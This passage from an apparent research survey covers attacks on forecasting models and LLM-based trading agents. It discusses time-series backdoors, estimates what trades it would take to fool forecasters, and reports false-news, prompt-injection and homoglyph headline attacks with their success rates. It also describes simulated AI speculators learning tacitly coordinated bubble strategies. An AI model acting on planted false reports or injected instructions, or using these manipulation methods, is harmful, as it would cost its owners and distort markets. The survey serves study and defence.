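BackTime is a direct attack, because the trigger appears in the same series whose forecast it changes. It would be hard to carry out with real trades, and hacking a data supplier would be more practical. In five years of daily prices, 3 percent of the time steps is about 38 occasions, and on each one the attacker would have to make the target's price follow the planted pattern for seven days.

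Detection later improved with SafeTime, a defence described by Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026). *The Target Betrays the Trigger* pointed out that an attacker can vary the trigger, but the model learns the false forecast only if a similar pattern repeatedly follows the trigger. SafeTime searches the training data for stretches that resemble one another more than the same hours on other days do, and replaces the suspicious values with estimates from the other series. It flagged 99.8 percent of the altered series across four kinds of backdoor attack. It reduced BackTime's effect, measured as the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, from 0.644 to 0.013. When the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and could test each attempt against it, SafeTime still found 351 of 352 altered series.

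The method might do much worse on share prices, because it needs data with a daily pattern in which the other series closely predict each one. In the traffic and electricity data, the other series typically explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in a given series. Other stocks explain far less of the variation in a stock's daily return.

### Forecasters that read many series

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of an indirect attack on stock data. Luszczynski altered the past prices of the stock being forecast. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six foundation models, which are large forecasters trained in advance on many kinds of data so that users can apply them without further training. Small changes could reverse a forecast's trend or shift the forecast up or down, but these attacks also altered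 the series that the model was forecasting.

Two circumstances in that study would also help an indirect attacker. The forecasts were most sensitive to the most recent values, so the attacker might not have to alter a long history. Anyone can download some foundation models, so a firm that used one unchanged would give the attacker white-box access.

An indirect attack works only if the model uses the other series, and some foundation models barely do. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, gave models a second series that was an exact copy of the target, shifted to reveal the target's future, so a model only had to copy it. In a test with NVIDIA's share price, the second series lowered the error of Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, by only 6.3 percent, but lowered the error of DLinear, a simple model with 840 parameters, by 62 percent.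 Manipulating a related asset would presumably have had little effect on Chronos-2's forecasts and a large effect on DLinear's. Extra training on such examples made Chronos-2 use the second series more, which should also make it easier to attack.

*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (Das, Goyal and Yadav, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that Chronos-2 forecast seven large American stocks better when it was given all seven together, with the average error falling from 8.4 to 7.1 percent. But the same method gave an error of only 0.034 percentage points for the ten-year Treasury yield one to three months ahead, which is less than the yield often moves in a day. The joint forecasts may have had access to the other series' future values. If so, the improvement doesn't show that the other stocks' past prices, which are all a real forecaster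 has, help Chronos-2 much.

Models built specifically for stocks vary just as much. Zhou and colleagues' DeltaLag, which relies on two "leaders" for each stock, is close to the four-stock example. Guo (2026), in *Nyström Attention Matches Full Attention for Cross-Sectional Stock Prediction*, examined the opposite extreme, MASTER, which processes about 300 Chinese stocks at once. MASTER uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each stock's data contributes to the forecast for every other stock. The weights were almost equal, equivalent to an even split among 278 stocks. The part of the result that all stocks share can't change their ranking much, and only small departures from equal weights distinguished one stock from another.

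An attacker would gain little from altering a single stock's data in a model like MASTER, and might choose the wrong stock. MASTER gave less weight to stocks that moved together, so the target's closest peers tended to matter less than other companies. The pattern of weights also changed almost completely within about 20 trading days. Small changes to dozens of stocks might still add up, but Guo did not attack the model.

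Where a model does rely on a related asset, it has no obvious way to tell a manipulated price from an ordinary one. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, studied this problem in a general form. Suppose that good news about an industry usually lifts both B and A. A model that can't see the news learns to expect a rise in A whenever B goes up. For a simple regression, Bai derives the response to a change in B as

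response = β + γπ

where β is the real effect of B on A, γ is the effect of the news on A, and π measures how strongly B's price indicates the news. If an attacker's purchases of B do nothing for A, β is zero, but the forecast still moves by γπ.

On artificial data, Bai found that four recent forecasters made this mistake at least as badly as the regression did. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 overreacted 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as the regression. These tests are only indirect evidence about manipulation, because they changed the planned future values of an input, while an attacker would change past values.

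A news feed may not solve the problem, even if it contains nothing to justify the rise in B. Supplying the missing cause removed the mistake in the regression, but when Bai gave it to Chronos-2, including its future values, the mistake shrank by only 42 percent. In TiRex-2 it did not shrink at all.

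## 2025 to 2026: whether real trades could produce the required prices

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker edited a price directly, but an attacker in a real market has to buy or sell until the price moves. In October 2025, Hofweber and colleagues argued that this is feasible and that small trades in a few stocks could even crash a whole market.

They call an adversarial example "realized" if someone changes the world so that accurate data fool the model. Their illustration is a pair of glasses with colored frames that made a face-recognition program mistake a male researcher for the actress Milla Jovovich in an unedited photograph. The glasses covered only a small part of the face, much as an attacker could afford to move the prices of only a few stocks in an index.

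### The Black Tuesday argument

Hofweber and colleagues named their attack after the stock market crash of 1929. In their main example, the attacker trains a stand-in model to forecast the Nasdaq index, estimates how much it would cost to move each stock's price, and rules out the stocks that would cost too much. The attacker then calculates which small price changes in the remaining stocks would make the stand-in predict a steep fall, and trades to produce those prices. If the attack also works on investment firms' own models, the firms sell and the index drops as predicted.

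The argument needs five premises, and Hofweber and colleagues support some much better than others.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Small changes to a few inputs can fool a model | Image experiments, some of which changed a single pixel |
| The same changes fool models the attacker has never seen | Experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models |
| Trades can produce the calculated prices | Goldblum and colleagues' order-book simulation |
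| Enough investors sell when their models predict a fall | A 2024 US Senate staff report on hedge funds' use of AI |
| The first sales lead to more sales | Reasoning only |

Liu and colleagues' results on electricity data support the first premise more directly than the image experiments do. The third premise is weaker than it looks, because Goldblum and colleagues' simulation replayed other traders' recorded actions, so those traders couldn't respond. The Senate report may show that funds use forecasting models, but it doesn't show how much they would sell after one alarming forecast. Hofweber and colleagues didn't run experiments on any of the premises or on the attack as a whole.

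They give three reasons why detection would be hard. The models' predictions would turn out to be correct, so nobody would suspect manipulation. A different person could manipulate each stock. Hardly anyone knows such an attack is possible.

The second reason is the best, because a modest purchase in one stock looks like any other purchase. The first is doubtful, because an accurate forecast doesn't explain why prices fell, and investors who find no bad news behind a fall have a reason to buy. Hofweber and colleagues expect nobody to correct the fall if the attack goes unnoticed, but buyers don't need to know about an attack to think shares have become cheap.

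### What it costs to move a price

Price impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. For a large order that a trader splits into many small ones, the usual estimate is the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the average price change, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price move), Q is the value of the trader's orders, V is the value of all trading in the stock on a normal day, and Y is a constant near 1. Because of the square root, moving the price twice as far takes four times as much trading.

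The strongest evidence for the law comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify individual traders. They treated each trader's consecutive purchases, or consecutive sales, as one large order and measured how far the price moved. They estimated the power for each stock rather than assuming a square root, which is a power of 0.5. The average of 2,299 estimates was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. The average for 1,293 active traders was 0.493, so the law seems to hold regardless of who is trading. However, the survey covered only stocks with more than 100,000 of these large orders, so it provides little evidence about the most thinly traded ones.

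*Beyond the square root* (2014) presents evidence that impact grows with the logarithm of an order's size rather than its square root. Vasaikar (2026) compared the two curves on Apple shares in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* and found that the square root fitted somewhat better.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues that a large order's effect on the price is largely mechanical. This matters because investors who buy a lot of a stock often know something about it, and the price may rise because of what they know, whereas an attacker's purchases contain no such information. In data from Tokyo, even the small pieces of a large order followed a square-root law, and the effect of each piece then faded in a regular way. Together these two patterns produce the square-root law for the whole order, without any assumption about what the trader knows. If that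 is right, an attacker's trades should move prices about as much as anyone else's.

Solving the law for Q gives the amount of trading needed for a given price change:

Q = V · (I / Yσ)²

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a share price by 0.5 percent, and Y is 1. For a smaller stock with 2 percent daily volatility and $20 million of daily turnover, this takes (0.5/2)², or one sixteenth, of a day's turnover, which is $1.25 million. For a large stock with 1.5 percent volatility and $5 billion of turnover, it takes one ninth of a day's turnover, or about $556 million.

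The attacker now owns the shares bought with this money, so the loss is only the amount paid above their original price. When a price rises along a square-root curve, the average price paid is two-thirds of the way from the start to the peak. The buyer therefore overpays by about 0.33 percent, or about $4,200 for the smaller stock and $1.85 million for the large one.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of Y. The cost is for buying only and leaves out fees.

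| Value of Y | Smaller stock: trades | Smaller stock: cost | Large stock: trades | Large stock: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 million | $4,200 | $556 million | $1.9 million |
| 0.84 (Tokyo average) | $1.8 million | $5,900 | $784 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.69 (Apple) | $2.6 million | $8,800 | $1.2 billion | $3.9 million |
| 0.34 (Apple, adjusted) | $10.8 million | $36,000 | $4.8 billion | $16 million |

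The last row is the least reliable. The Apple data don't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same large order, and then halved Y because another study had found that this method roughly doubles it. But the explanation given is that the method overstates the size of each trader's order, which by itself would make Y look too small.

Selling the shares again also costs money. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) models a trader who buys quickly and then immediately sells at the same rate. The price returns to its starting point in much less than a quarter of the time it took to rise, so the average selling price is below the average buying price. An attacker who waited for the price to return to normal before selling would pay above the normal price and then sell below it by about the same amount, losing roughly $8,300 in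 total on the smaller stock and $3.7 million on the large one. Chance price movements could easily matter more, since $1.25 million of the smaller stock typically gains or loses about $25,000 in an ordinary day.

Money alone doesn't rule out the attack. Pushing ten of the smaller stocks up by 0.5 percent would tie up $12.5 million and cost about $42,000 before the attacker sold anything. Hofweber and colleagues have in mind a state or a large company, and either could easily afford that.

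### Cheap stocks may not matter to the model

The stocks whose prices are cheapest to move are useful to an attacker only if they affect the model's forecast. If one stock has half the weight of another in the forecast, its price has to move twice as far to have the same effect. That takes four times as much trading and costs eight times as much, because the buyer also overpays by twice as much on every share.

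In the earlier four-stock forecast, B had a weight of 0.40 and D had 0.05. Suppose B is the large stock and D is the smaller one. Raising B by 0.5 percent adds 0.20 points to the forecast. D would have to rise by 4 percent to do the same. Under the square-root law, that rise would take $80 million of trades, four times D's daily turnover, and cost about $2.1 million, slightly more than manipulating B. An unexplained 4 percent rise in D would also be much easier to notice than a 0.5 percent rise in B.

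The smaller of these two stocks is therefore cheaper to use if its weight is more than about an eighth of the larger one's. Real models vary in whether they give small stocks that much weight. Cohen and Frazzini's informative customers were mostly large companies, and large companies dominate an index such as the Nasdaq. Hofweber and colleagues reply that a small company can still be a good predictor of an index it barely affects. That is possible, but an attacker would have to find such a company, and the stand-in model might rely on it when the real models don't.

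Trades can't control prices precisely enough to reproduce the attack by Nehemya and colleagues, who edited a data feed and fooled their models by changing prices by about 0.026 percent. If a model reacts to changes that small, large stocks look more attractive to an attacker, because a push of that size in the large stock above would take only about $1.5 million of trades. But the attacker would have to produce a different tiny push in each of 25 consecutive minutes.

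### Noise, fading and other traders

The square-root law describes an average, and a single order can have a very different result. Vasaikar looked at periods of a minute or more in which buyers or sellers of Apple shares clearly dominated, and the price moved in the expected direction in 86 percent of them.

Ordinary price changes are also large compared with the attacker's. A stock with 1.5 percent daily volatility typically moves by about 0.08 percent in a minute, three times the size of Nehemya and colleagues' changes. These movements matter less for a simple weighted forecast like the four-stock one, where pushing B up by half a point raises the forecast by the same amount whatever the other stocks do. In a neural network, the best push usually depends on all the other prices, which keep changing while the attacker trades.

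Hofweber and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of an attacker who plans changes to ten stocks over ten time steps, but another stock might move unexpectedly after the fifth. They suggest recalculating the plan at every step. They also mention a universal perturbation like Nehemya and colleagues', which works on almost any data, but expect it to be less effective and harder to produce through trades. They acknowledge that nobody seems to have studied either approach properly.

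Once the attacker stops buying, the price starts to fall back. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 8 million large orders by institutions in the US stock market. On average, two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day and one-third after about 50 days. The long-run figure is uncertain because ordinary market noise dominates by then, as *Order flow and price formation* (2021) points out. Earlier research had suggested that the impact stays at two-thirds of its peak, according to *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025). In that case a buyer would break even on paper, because the average price paid is also two-thirds of the way from the starting price to the peak.

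Because price impact fades, it is more expensive to attack a model that reads only closing prices. To leave the smaller stock 0.5 percent higher at the close, a typical order would have to push it up 0.75 percent at the peak, which takes $2.8 million of trades instead of $1.25 million. An attacker's impact may also fade more completely than an institution's, because no good news will arrive later to justify the higher price.

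Arbitrageurs, who bet that unusual price gaps will close, speed up the reversal. If B rises for no apparent reason and A, the target, doesn't, they may sell B and buy A. Selling B undoes the attacker's work, but buying A raises its price, as the attacker wanted the model's users to do. Arbitrage could therefore help an attacker who wants to raise A's price but hurt one who needs B to stay high for several days.

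Trades in one stock can also move another stock's price directly, an effect economists call cross-impact. *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) found it in both directions between stocks and found that it fades over time. The effect seems fairly weak for any one pair. Adding trading data from a single closely correlated stock improved predictions of a stock's price only modestly, and less than adding data from the whole market did.

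Even weak cross-impact complicates the attack that Liu and colleagues describe. Their calculation leaves the target's own history unchanged, but buying B may also slightly raise the prices of A, C and D. The attacker would have to account for these side effects, which are hard to measure.

### One price at each moment

If a model uses a moving window of the last 96 hours, each hourly price is an input to 96 successive forecasts. Many published attacks give the same price a different value in each forecast, which a trader can't do.

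Suppose a model forecasts the target from B's last two hourly returns:

forecast = 0.6 × latest return − 0.4 × previous return

An attacker pushes B up by 0.5 percent, which adds 0.30 points to the forecast. An hour later, that rise has become the previous return, and it lowers the new forecast by 0.20 points. Someone editing the data could erase the earlier rise, but a trader who wants to keep the forecast 0.30 points too high has to push B up by another 0.83 percent in the second hour and 1.06 percent in the third.

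By then B is about 2.4 percent above where it would have been. If B is the smaller stock from the cost example, this takes about $28 million of trades, which is more than the stock's normal daily turnover. The first hour alone takes $1.25 million. One false forecast may be enough to trigger one purchase, but the next forecast would then be too low, and the model's user might sell again.

Researchers have started to design attacks without these contradictions. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* gives each moment a single change. For every moment, a program adds up how changing the value would affect the error in all the windows that contain it. It then moves the value slightly in the direction that most increases the total error, and repeats this ten times for the whole series.

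On data from electricity transformers, the new attack raised the average squared error of four models by 11 percent. Older attacks can be made consistent by picking one of their contradictory changes at random for each moment, but the best of these raised the error by only 6 percent. The new attack also transferred better between models than the older attacks did, even when those were allowed to make contradictory changes.

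But the damage was modest for an attacker who could change every value by up to 10 percent. By the square-root law, moving the smaller stock by 10 percent would take $500 million of trades, or 25 days' turnover. That figure is only a rough indication, because the law hasn't been tested on orders anywhere near that large. A trader also can't move a price from 10 percent too high at one moment to 10 percent too low at the next without a huge sale.

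The method also relies on information that a trader would not have when placing a trade. It calculates each change using the true future values and windows that extend well past the moment being changed.

### Attacking as the data arrive

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who works in real time and remembers only recent data. The attacker has white-box access to a neural network that forecasts household electricity use, and changes the incoming data at fewer than 10 percent of time steps.

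To choose those steps, the program uses the model's prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value with a certain probability. It attacks when the interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones. A wide interval means the forecast is less certain than usual, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence. Many of the attacks came when electricity use was at its peak.

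The error at the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times as large as under an older attack that did not target particular moments. This ratio doesn't show how much either attack increased the model's normal error. Some of the difference probably comes from targeting moments that were already hard to forecast. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues did not report the error at the same steps without an attack, which would have shown how much.

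The selective attack was also harder to detect. On one dataset, a detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for the older attack and 0.17 for the selective one. The detector still caught many altered inputs but also flagged many genuine ones.

Waiting for the right moment would be even more useful to a trader, who has to pay each time to move the price. According to the square-root law, a stock that is twice as volatile takes only a quarter as much trading to move by the same amount. Its price also varies twice as much without the attacker's trades, so the attacker would have less control over where it ended up. The experiment can't show which effect matters more, because the attacker edited electricity data rather than trading stocks.

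### Whether the models would agree, and their users would sell

Even if the attacker can produce the required prices, the Black Tuesday attack needs many firms' models to make the same mistake at about the same time. Hofweber and colleagues rely on the models' shared training data for this, but firms choose different stocks, time windows and forecasting horizons. A price pattern that makes one model predict a fall over the next hour may have no effect on a model that forecasts next month's return from daily closing prices. The best transfer results come from models with much more in common, such as Nehemya and colleagues' networks, which shared code.

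Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer a formula for how the use of AI could make a whole market riskier:

r = φρβ / λ′

In this formula, φ is the share of the market that uses AI, ρ is how closely the AI systems' signals agree, β is how strongly their predictions feed back into prices, and λ′ measures price impact. Because the first three are multiplied together, widespread use of AI creates little risk of this kind if the signals hardly agree. The Black Tuesday attack would work only if φ, ρ and β were all fairly high. Hofweber and colleagues have evidence only that many firms use forecasting models.

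A large fall would also take heavy selling. Under the square-root law, pushing down the large stock in the cost example by 1 percent would take about $2.2 billion of sales. A 5 percent fall would take 25 times as much, around $56 billion, or 11 days' turnover. Pushing down an index would take even more, because it contains many such stocks. The forecasting models' users would be unlikely to sell that much by themselves, so a crash would depend on other investors also selling or on buyers withdrawing.

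Buyers sometimes disappear, as they did in the Flash Crash of 2010. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites that example and derives a threshold at which market makers stop offering to trade. In its model, they don't return as soon as conditions improve to the point where they left, an effect physicists call hysteresis. With fewer people willing to buy, each sale pushes the price down further than the square-root law predicts for a normal day. This makes the last premise of the Black Tuesday argument more believable for a market already under stress. It gives less reason to expect a crash on a calm day, when an attacker's small changes would be easiest to control.

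### Speculators who exploit trend followers

Other research suggests that trading programs could profit from other investors' predictable behavior without fooling a forecasting model. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Goldstein's simulations with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which AI speculators learned to push a price too far and then profit from investors who chase trends.

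The simulated market has three main groups of traders, according to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), which summarizes the research. Positive-feedback investors buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs bet against mispricing but have limited means to do so. A small number of speculators have information about what the stock is really worth.

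AI programs play the speculators. They use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates the relevant entry:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest result

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. The program mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case it works better. In the researchers' earlier work, programs of this kind reacted only to past results. The newer ones can also account for how a trade now will affect what they can earn later.

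When good news raises the stock's true value, the planning programs all buy heavily and push the price above that value. The rising price leads the trend followers to buy too. The speculators then sell to them, and the price returns to the true value. The same thing can happen in reverse after bad news. Programs that only reacted did not behave this way.

Such a plan is hard to sustain because each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once the price is far too high, and because the others have little power to punish a speculator who deviates if no large bubble forms. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning rules that depend on whether the price crosses certain thresholds. In the simpler version from the earlier work, as Goldstein describes it, a price beyond the threshold is a sign that someone has deviated, and the others respond by trading aggressively,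 which lowers everyone's profits. The result depends on the trend followers, as the programs settled on these destabilizing strategies when trend-following was strong.

Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as evidence about real markets because AI programs, unlike human volunteers, have no information about whether they are in an experiment. That removes one common concern about experiments, but a larger one is that the researchers wrote the rules for the other investors in the simulation. Real trend followers may be less predictable, or may stop chasing trends after losing money a few times.

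The idea is older than AI trading. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had shown that rational speculators may amplify the effect of trend followers, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives a similar result for programs that learn. The paper also concludes that a regulator would need a statistic that tracks prices over time to detect such behavior, such as the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short periods.

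Exploiting trend followers requires less knowledge than fooling a forecasting model. Hofweber and colleagues' attacker needs a stand-in model that shares the real models' hidden weaknesses, and changes prices so little that a person looking at them would see nothing odd. The speculators in the simulation only need other investors to buy when prices rise. They cause a large, visible move in the stock they are trading, and the trend followers correctly see that the price has risen but wrongly expect the rise to last.

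The speculators also make money, whereas Hofweber and colleagues expect an attack on an index to lose money. A profitable strategy is more likely to appear in real markets, because a firm could end up using it just by telling a program to maximize profits.

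## 2025 to 2026: false news and trading agents built on language models

A sentiment model such as FinBERT turns a news story into a score, and a separate rule determines whether to trade. A trading agent uses a language model for both steps, and the model reads market data and text together and chooses an order. A false story that the model treats as true can therefore lead directly to a trade.

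### From a news feed to an order

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a very simple trading agent, built from 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The code gives the model a snapshot of one stock, including its price and measures calculated from past prices, such as moving averages. It also provides the agent's current position, the money available and a block of news text. The model's standing instructions are to follow trends and hold only one position at a time.

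The model outputs an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position automatically, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss. With $20,000 available and a share price of $50, the output might be to buy 320 shares and sell them if the price rises to $54 or falls to $48. Ordinary code then sends the order to a broker.

Other, slower designs split the work among several agents that act as analysts, a trader and a risk manager. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that one popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision.

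In 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents built on language models to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 of these accounts by September. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents trade on news or how much money they control.

### Instructions and false evidence

An attacker can feed an agent two kinds of text. One gives it instructions, for example to ignore its owner's rules, which security researchers call prompt injection. The other gives it false evidence, such as a report of an event that would justify a trade if it had happened. An agent that sells after a false report of a fraud investigation is doing what its owner asked, and a filter that looks for commands won't catch the report because it contains none.

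Wang and Saxena compared the two. Their attacker can only post in public, has no money to trade with, and doesn't know which model the agent uses. However, the experiments put each false item directly into the agent's news text, so the results don't account for the chance that a real post would never reach the agent.

The main test used 25 false items about each of 15 US stocks and ran each combination ten times, for 3,750 decisions. Another 3,000 decisions tested 20 texts containing instructions, and smaller experiments brought the total to about 10,000. An attack counted as successful if the action or the number of shares differed from the agent's decision without the added text. Random variation in the model's answers can't explain the successes, because 150 repeats without added text produced no changes.

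| Type of text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| False set of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Same false conclusion from several apparent sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Instructions that claim authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions that replace existing ones | 16.9% |
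| Instructions to bypass a trading rule | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All instructions** | **13.8%** |

The agent had no tools to misuse, so the last type of instruction could hardly work as intended. Excluding that type, the average for instructions rises to 16 percent, still about a quarter of the rate for false information.

Two of the false items, both reporting serious misconduct by a senior executive, changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. With only 15 stocks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share affected is 78 to 100 percent. The ten repeats add little evidence, because the researchers set the model to vary its answers only slightly. Three stocks had a success rate of exactly 40.0 percent, as expected if ten of the 25 items worked every time and the other 15 never did.

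In the main tests, the researchers also labeled the false items as adversarial, which should have made the attack harder. If the instructions carried the same label, it may have weakened them more than the false items, since a warning gives a model an obvious reason to disobey a command. Wang and Saxena later removed the label from some of the false reports but not from the instructions.

Another experiment suggests that instructions aren't always weaker than false information. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents based on GPT-4.1, using data on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks from the first three months of 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted. Replacing a tenth of the news articles with false ones succeeded on 22 percent of days when the attacker wanted the agents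 to sell and 19 percent when the attacker wanted them to buy. Adding instructions to a tenth of the social-media posts succeeded on 30 and 24 percent. The differences between the two attacks are small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign of the large advantage for false information that Wang and Saxena found.

### What made a false report work

Wang and Saxena edited several false reports without changing the event they described. When they removed the source or the signs of urgency from a report that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero. Saying that the report was unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 percent. The agent seems to have treated the style of breaking news as evidence that the news was true.

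The drop to zero comes from one base report on one stock, with five nearly identical runs of each edited version. This result shows that these details can determine the outcome, but not how often they do. A filter that rejected urgent, sourced reports would also reject most real breaking news.

The effect also depended on what the agent had planned to do. False technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12 percent when it had planned to buy. This makes sense because additional reasons to buy would not change a decision to buy. False reports of specific events worked on 69 percent of planned holds and on every planned purchase.

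Success rates ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon, varying more between stocks than between types of false information. Some of this variation comes from the agent's plans on the test day, as it had planned to hold all six of the most exposed stocks. The ranking may change, since in a later experiment on a different date the agent planned to buy Amazon rather than hold it.

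The agent's decisions depended on which company a report named. When the researchers put reports naming one company into the news about another, only 7 percent changed the decision, and most of these cases involved companies in related businesses. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed didn't weaken the attack, but these were general market items and none contradicted the false report. A quick denial from the company would be a harder test.

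Wang and Saxena ran 990 attacks based on 22 kinds of event to see whether attackers got the trade they wanted. Rumors of new export controls changed 87 percent of decisions, but reports of an SEC investigation changed only 29 percent. Good news usually worked better than bad. False reports of strong earnings changed 71 percent of decisions, while false reports of weak earnings changed 22 percent, probably because an agent that owns no shares has less reason to react to bad news.

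Of the 990 attacks, 543 changed the decision, and 474 produced the intended trade. Those 474 are 87 percent of the changed decisions and 48 percent of all attacks. In another 60 cases, bad news cancelled a planned purchase without leading to a sale, which would still suit an attacker who wants the price to fall. The other nine changes went in the wrong direction.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a result from it might be weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks with larger models.

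| Model | False reports of events | False indicators | Apparent agreement of sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o ignored the false indicators, which it could compare with the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to compare a report of executive misconduct with. GPT-5, which works through a problem before answering, ignored those reports for the two stocks it did not hold, but often acted on them for the three it did. The figures for false indicators and apparent agreement each come from one item and five stocks, so GPT-5's weaker result on indicators may not be typical.

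Removing the adversarial label had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model Anthropic released in 2026. It never changed its action when the item was labeled, but it changed its action in 46 percent of runs when the same item appeared as the first ordinary headline in the feed. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, changed theirs in 60 to 72 percent of runs without the label. A safety test that labels its attacks could therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

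In their earlier paper, from September 2026, Wang and Saxena used newer models. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that each model held 300 shares, then showed them an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two sold in every case, nearly always the whole position. A report of an SEC investigation was among the less effective reports against GPT-4o-mini, but that agent owned no shares at the time.

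The same paper also tested the models on real hoaxes. In 2000, a false press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they were given a version of that release. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold in response to the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, but Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

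Luna's answers show that a model can be appropriately suspicious without a special defence. Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time when the 2013 tweet named President Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96 percent of the time. It had apparently recognized a famous event from its training data. That won't help against a new hoax, so a test that uses the original tweet can mislead.

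These tests cover models from several companies, but none of the most capable ones available by the end of 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that most retail investors would use cheap, fast models, since a slower one may trade after the price has already reacted. That argument is reasonable for small accounts, but an investment firm can afford a better model and a second check.

### Changing headlines, instructions and memory

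Other studies give the attacker more access. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested a trading system that combines a price forecast with the sentiment of headlines. Their attacker can alter headlines about one stock on one day, either as a dishonest writer or by breaking into the system that delivers them. In one version of the attack, the attacker replaces letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the system doesn't recognize the company and misses the news. In the other, the attacker adds words that a web browser hides but a program still reads.

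FinBERT got the headline wrong 99 percent of the time when it contained look-alike letters and 67 percent of the time when it contained hidden words. The single day of altered news lowered the system's annual return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7, according to a summary in Ren, Zhang and colleagues' *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The system stayed profitable in the 14-month simulation, so its owner might not have noticed. One day can matter this much because a system that misses a purchase also misses whatever the stock earns afterwards.

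Software can detect these changes even though people can't see them. A program could convert look-alike letters to standard ones and discard any text that a browser wouldn't display, but neither step would stop a false report written in ordinary, visible text.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, used a language model to rewrite genuine news, for example by changing a figure or the cause of an event. Their program records which kinds of change have affected the agent's trades before and uses those more often. If a kind of change has worked h times, its weight is

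w = 1 + αh

where α sets how strongly past successes count. With α = 1, a kind that has worked three times gets four times the weight of one that has never worked.

Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the altered news made up 69 percent of what the agent retrieved, and the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.7 percent). The strongest rival method changed 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attack also added a psychological bias, such as an excessive fear of losses, to the agent's instructions, which someone who can only post news could not do. Without that step, the attack changed 14 decisions.

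Giving the agent a summary of recent price movements, and of what had followed similar movements in the past, reduced the number to 11. The summary may have helped the agent detect stories that didn't fit the market. It would be less useful against a report of something that had supposedly just happened, because past prices can't contradict it.

*TradeTrap* (2025) divides an agent into four parts, one each for gathering data, forming a strategy, tracking holdings and placing orders. It tests attacks on each part, including false data, injected instructions and changes to the agent's memory or its record of holdings. Most of these attacks require access to the system or its tools, so they are more like editing a price feed than posting on social media.

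The success rates in these studies are hard to compare because the attackers have different powers and "success" means different things.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item in the news text | Any change in action or number of shares | 62% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines about one stock on one day | FinBERT handles the headline wrongly | 67% or 99% |
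| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Daily news and the agent's instructions | Any change in action | 27% |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of news articles | The action the attacker wants | 19–22% |

### Whether a team of agents is safer

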